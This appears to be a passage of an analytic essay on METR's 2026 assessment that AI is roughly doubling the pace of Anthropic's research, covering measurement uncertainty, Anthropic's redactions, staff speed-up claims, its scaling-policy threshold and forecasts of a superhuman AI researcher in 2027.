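This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year, and one exceptional model adds nine extra points at once. After a year the index has risen 19 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. Only later models can show which of these happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress fairly well. The internal models that came afterwards do not fit that pattern. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate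 from about 1.7, as reported in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

### How firm the figure is

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or which scale to use. An index like AECI measures progress on a scale of task difficulty, so solving several of the hardest tasks for the first time counts as a large gain if the scale places them far apart and a small one if it places them close together. METR tried different assumptions of this kind, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so on the published numbers alone the acceleration could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly threefold.

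The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the lower figure misleading. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic's own models have become overfitted to the benchmarks.

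The mix of tasks in an index may also affect how much acceleration it shows. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tried to find out why Anthropic's index showed more acceleration than Epoch's public one. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Programming is more relevant than mathematics to the feedback loop in AI research, but an index weighted towards what a company is best at will probably make that company look better.

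METR estimates that AI progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Public models that METR tested the same month did much worse on work that needs judgment, so a doubled pace on gradable tasks doesn't imply a doubled pace on everything.

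### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

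METR's conclusion is hard for readers to assess because they can't see the redacted evidence. METR implies that this evidence strengthens its case, and it had already shown with the February risk report that it was willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it, so someone else with the same documents might have settled on 1.5.

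METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A second assessment by a different group would therefore be very valuable, though none of these weaknesses suggests that the estimate is too high or too low.

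### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

METR is most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for any acceleration. Hiring is harder to dismiss, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic has tripled in size since early 2025, but it was growing before that, and steady staff growth already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company began to grow faster or hired unusually good people.

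A new research method could also explain an acceleration. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People invented those models, so progress can speed up for a while without AI doing much of the research. METR's baseline already includes the first reasoning models, so they can't explain a further rise by themselves. A later discovery of the same kind could, and because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how well METR ruled that out.

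The best published evidence for AI's role is the account of how researchers' work has changed. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and one of them told METR that they now try far more ideas. One would expect this effect if code took less time to write. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". The acceleration so far seems to come mainly from people working with agents, which doesn't require an agent that can replace a researcher.

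### What the August risk report left out

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also gave METR a less definite private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

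METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story.

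METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with the report's main conclusion, that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They included one the company called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anyone who judged the company's progress by its products in August would have missed this model.

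### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

In October, Anthropic employees said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is six times METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's progress, but both could be roughly right because employees' speed at their own work is not the same measure as the company's progress.

Part of the difference is that researchers' labour is only one input to progress. With the growth rates and equal weights from the last section, a true twelvefold increase in labour would make progress about twice as fast. Cotra therefore thinks the staff reports match her calculated labour gain of roughly 10 times surprisingly well. The match is weaker support than it looks because her figure is very uncertain and the reports are very rough.

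They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji. METR gave them little weight because people put so little thought into their answers. Its earlier review of the February risk report (METR, 2026) had criticised a more formal staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The review also noted that METR's 2025 trial had shown how badly people judge their own speed-up.

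People may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most when they answer. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at two thirds of the week's work and no faster at the rest, the whole week's work goes only 2.6 times as fast.

Extra output can also be worth less than the original output. Suppose a researcher ranks ideas from best to worst, and the best is worth 1 unit, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If the researcher used to test the top two ideas each week and now tests the top 24, they could truthfully report a twelvefold gain in experiments. But the total value would have risen only from 1.5 units to about 3.8, a gain of about 2.5 times.

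An earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain raised similar doubts. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or trade them for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay considered that very unlikely in the spring of 2026.

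Code output gives a slightly firmer starting point. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as useful as before. In a simple version of this argument, coding has a weight of one third in research output, so eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the condition that each line is as useful as before is hard to meet. If half of the new code were padding, the same calculation would give 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times the output.

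### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

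In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its review, METR is more cautious but finds it plausible that the July models had crossed it months earlier.

The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the last year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 15% above METR's baseline, the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.9/1.15, or about 1.65, which is well short of the policy's threshold. But AI was already helping somewhat by the end of METR's baseline period. If it had raised the average pace by 10%, the speedup relative to a period without AI is 1.9 × 1.1, or about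 2.1.

The words "plausibly" and "expect" both make the threshold easier to cross, because Anthropic doesn't need proof that AI is the cause or a full year of data confirming the pace. If the policy requires AI on its own to have doubled progress, METR's guess of 80% puts Anthropic slightly below the threshold. But Anthropic's own central estimate was just under two in August, and its models have improved since, so it can't easily argue that it doesn't expect to reach two. Cotra's reading therefore seems more natural, even though the measured rate could be above or below the threshold.

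It is less clear what crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to do. The policy it abandoned in February tied specific safeguards to its threshold, but METR describes the current threshold as an early warning. This suggests that crossing it mainly requires Anthropic to make a fuller case in its risk reports, and probably doesn't require it to stop training stronger models.

### What OpenAI has published

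OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use agents. For example, it counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Anthropic's ratio that month was about twice as high, at six to one. The companies may count agent time differently, and neither figure measures what the agents achieved, so the ratios don't show that Anthropic is twice as far along.

None of OpenAI's figures measures how fast its models are improving. For a comparison with Anthropic, OpenAI would have to publish its internal models' scores on one index, dated by when its staff began using each model. The nearest substitute is METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined, but it can't show whether OpenAI is speeding up less than Anthropic or has been better at benchmarks for longer.

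### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project turned it into a forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic comes out close to that. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

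This is five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed story about runaway AI progress that many readers found far too fast when it appeared in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

Everyone who wrote the post now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The group uses this term for AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to reach these forecasts.

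| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each further point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Reported labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
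| Filtered forecasting model | Simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The last method starts from the group's existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for the unknown quantities. The forecasters discard every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate and see when the milestone arrives in the rest. The date moves later if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. Because the original model assigned a very low probability to today's pace, only a small and unusual group of simulations remains, and the date depends on what those few have in common.

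The agreement between the rows should count for less because they are not independent. They all use METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3. If 80% of that came from AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, so the forecast would lose most of its new evidence.

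There is also the question of how far one uncertain measurement should move a forecast. Suppose a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand. Suppose also that METR's team would have reached its conclusion 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. The chance that it is real would then be

(0.04 × 0.6)/(0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

That is five times as likely as before, but still unlikely. Lifland and colleagues can reasonably reply that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, and that Anthropic's own August estimate pointed the same way. But they could not establish what was wrong with the model. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors.

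Cotra goes further, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that no bottleneck slows progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. The disagreement over whether experiments need ever more compute therefore remains about as open as before.

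### Doubts about what the index measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against forecasts like these before METR's assessment appeared. They doubt that faster progress on tasks a computer can grade will carry over to everything else, and this doubt applies directly to an index like AECI.

METR's caveats support part of this. AECI could start rising twice as fast even if models' ability to choose a research direction, or to notice that a vague request has two meanings, improved no faster than before. The forecast for 2027 needs that judgment to improve too, because a company can't do without its human researchers while they still have to choose the experiments. The objection weakens the narrower finding about Anthropic much less. Even if all the extra progress is in gradable tasks, those include most of the programming that employers might want to hand over, and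 a buyer in 2027 could find that a trial from 2026 is badly out of date.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
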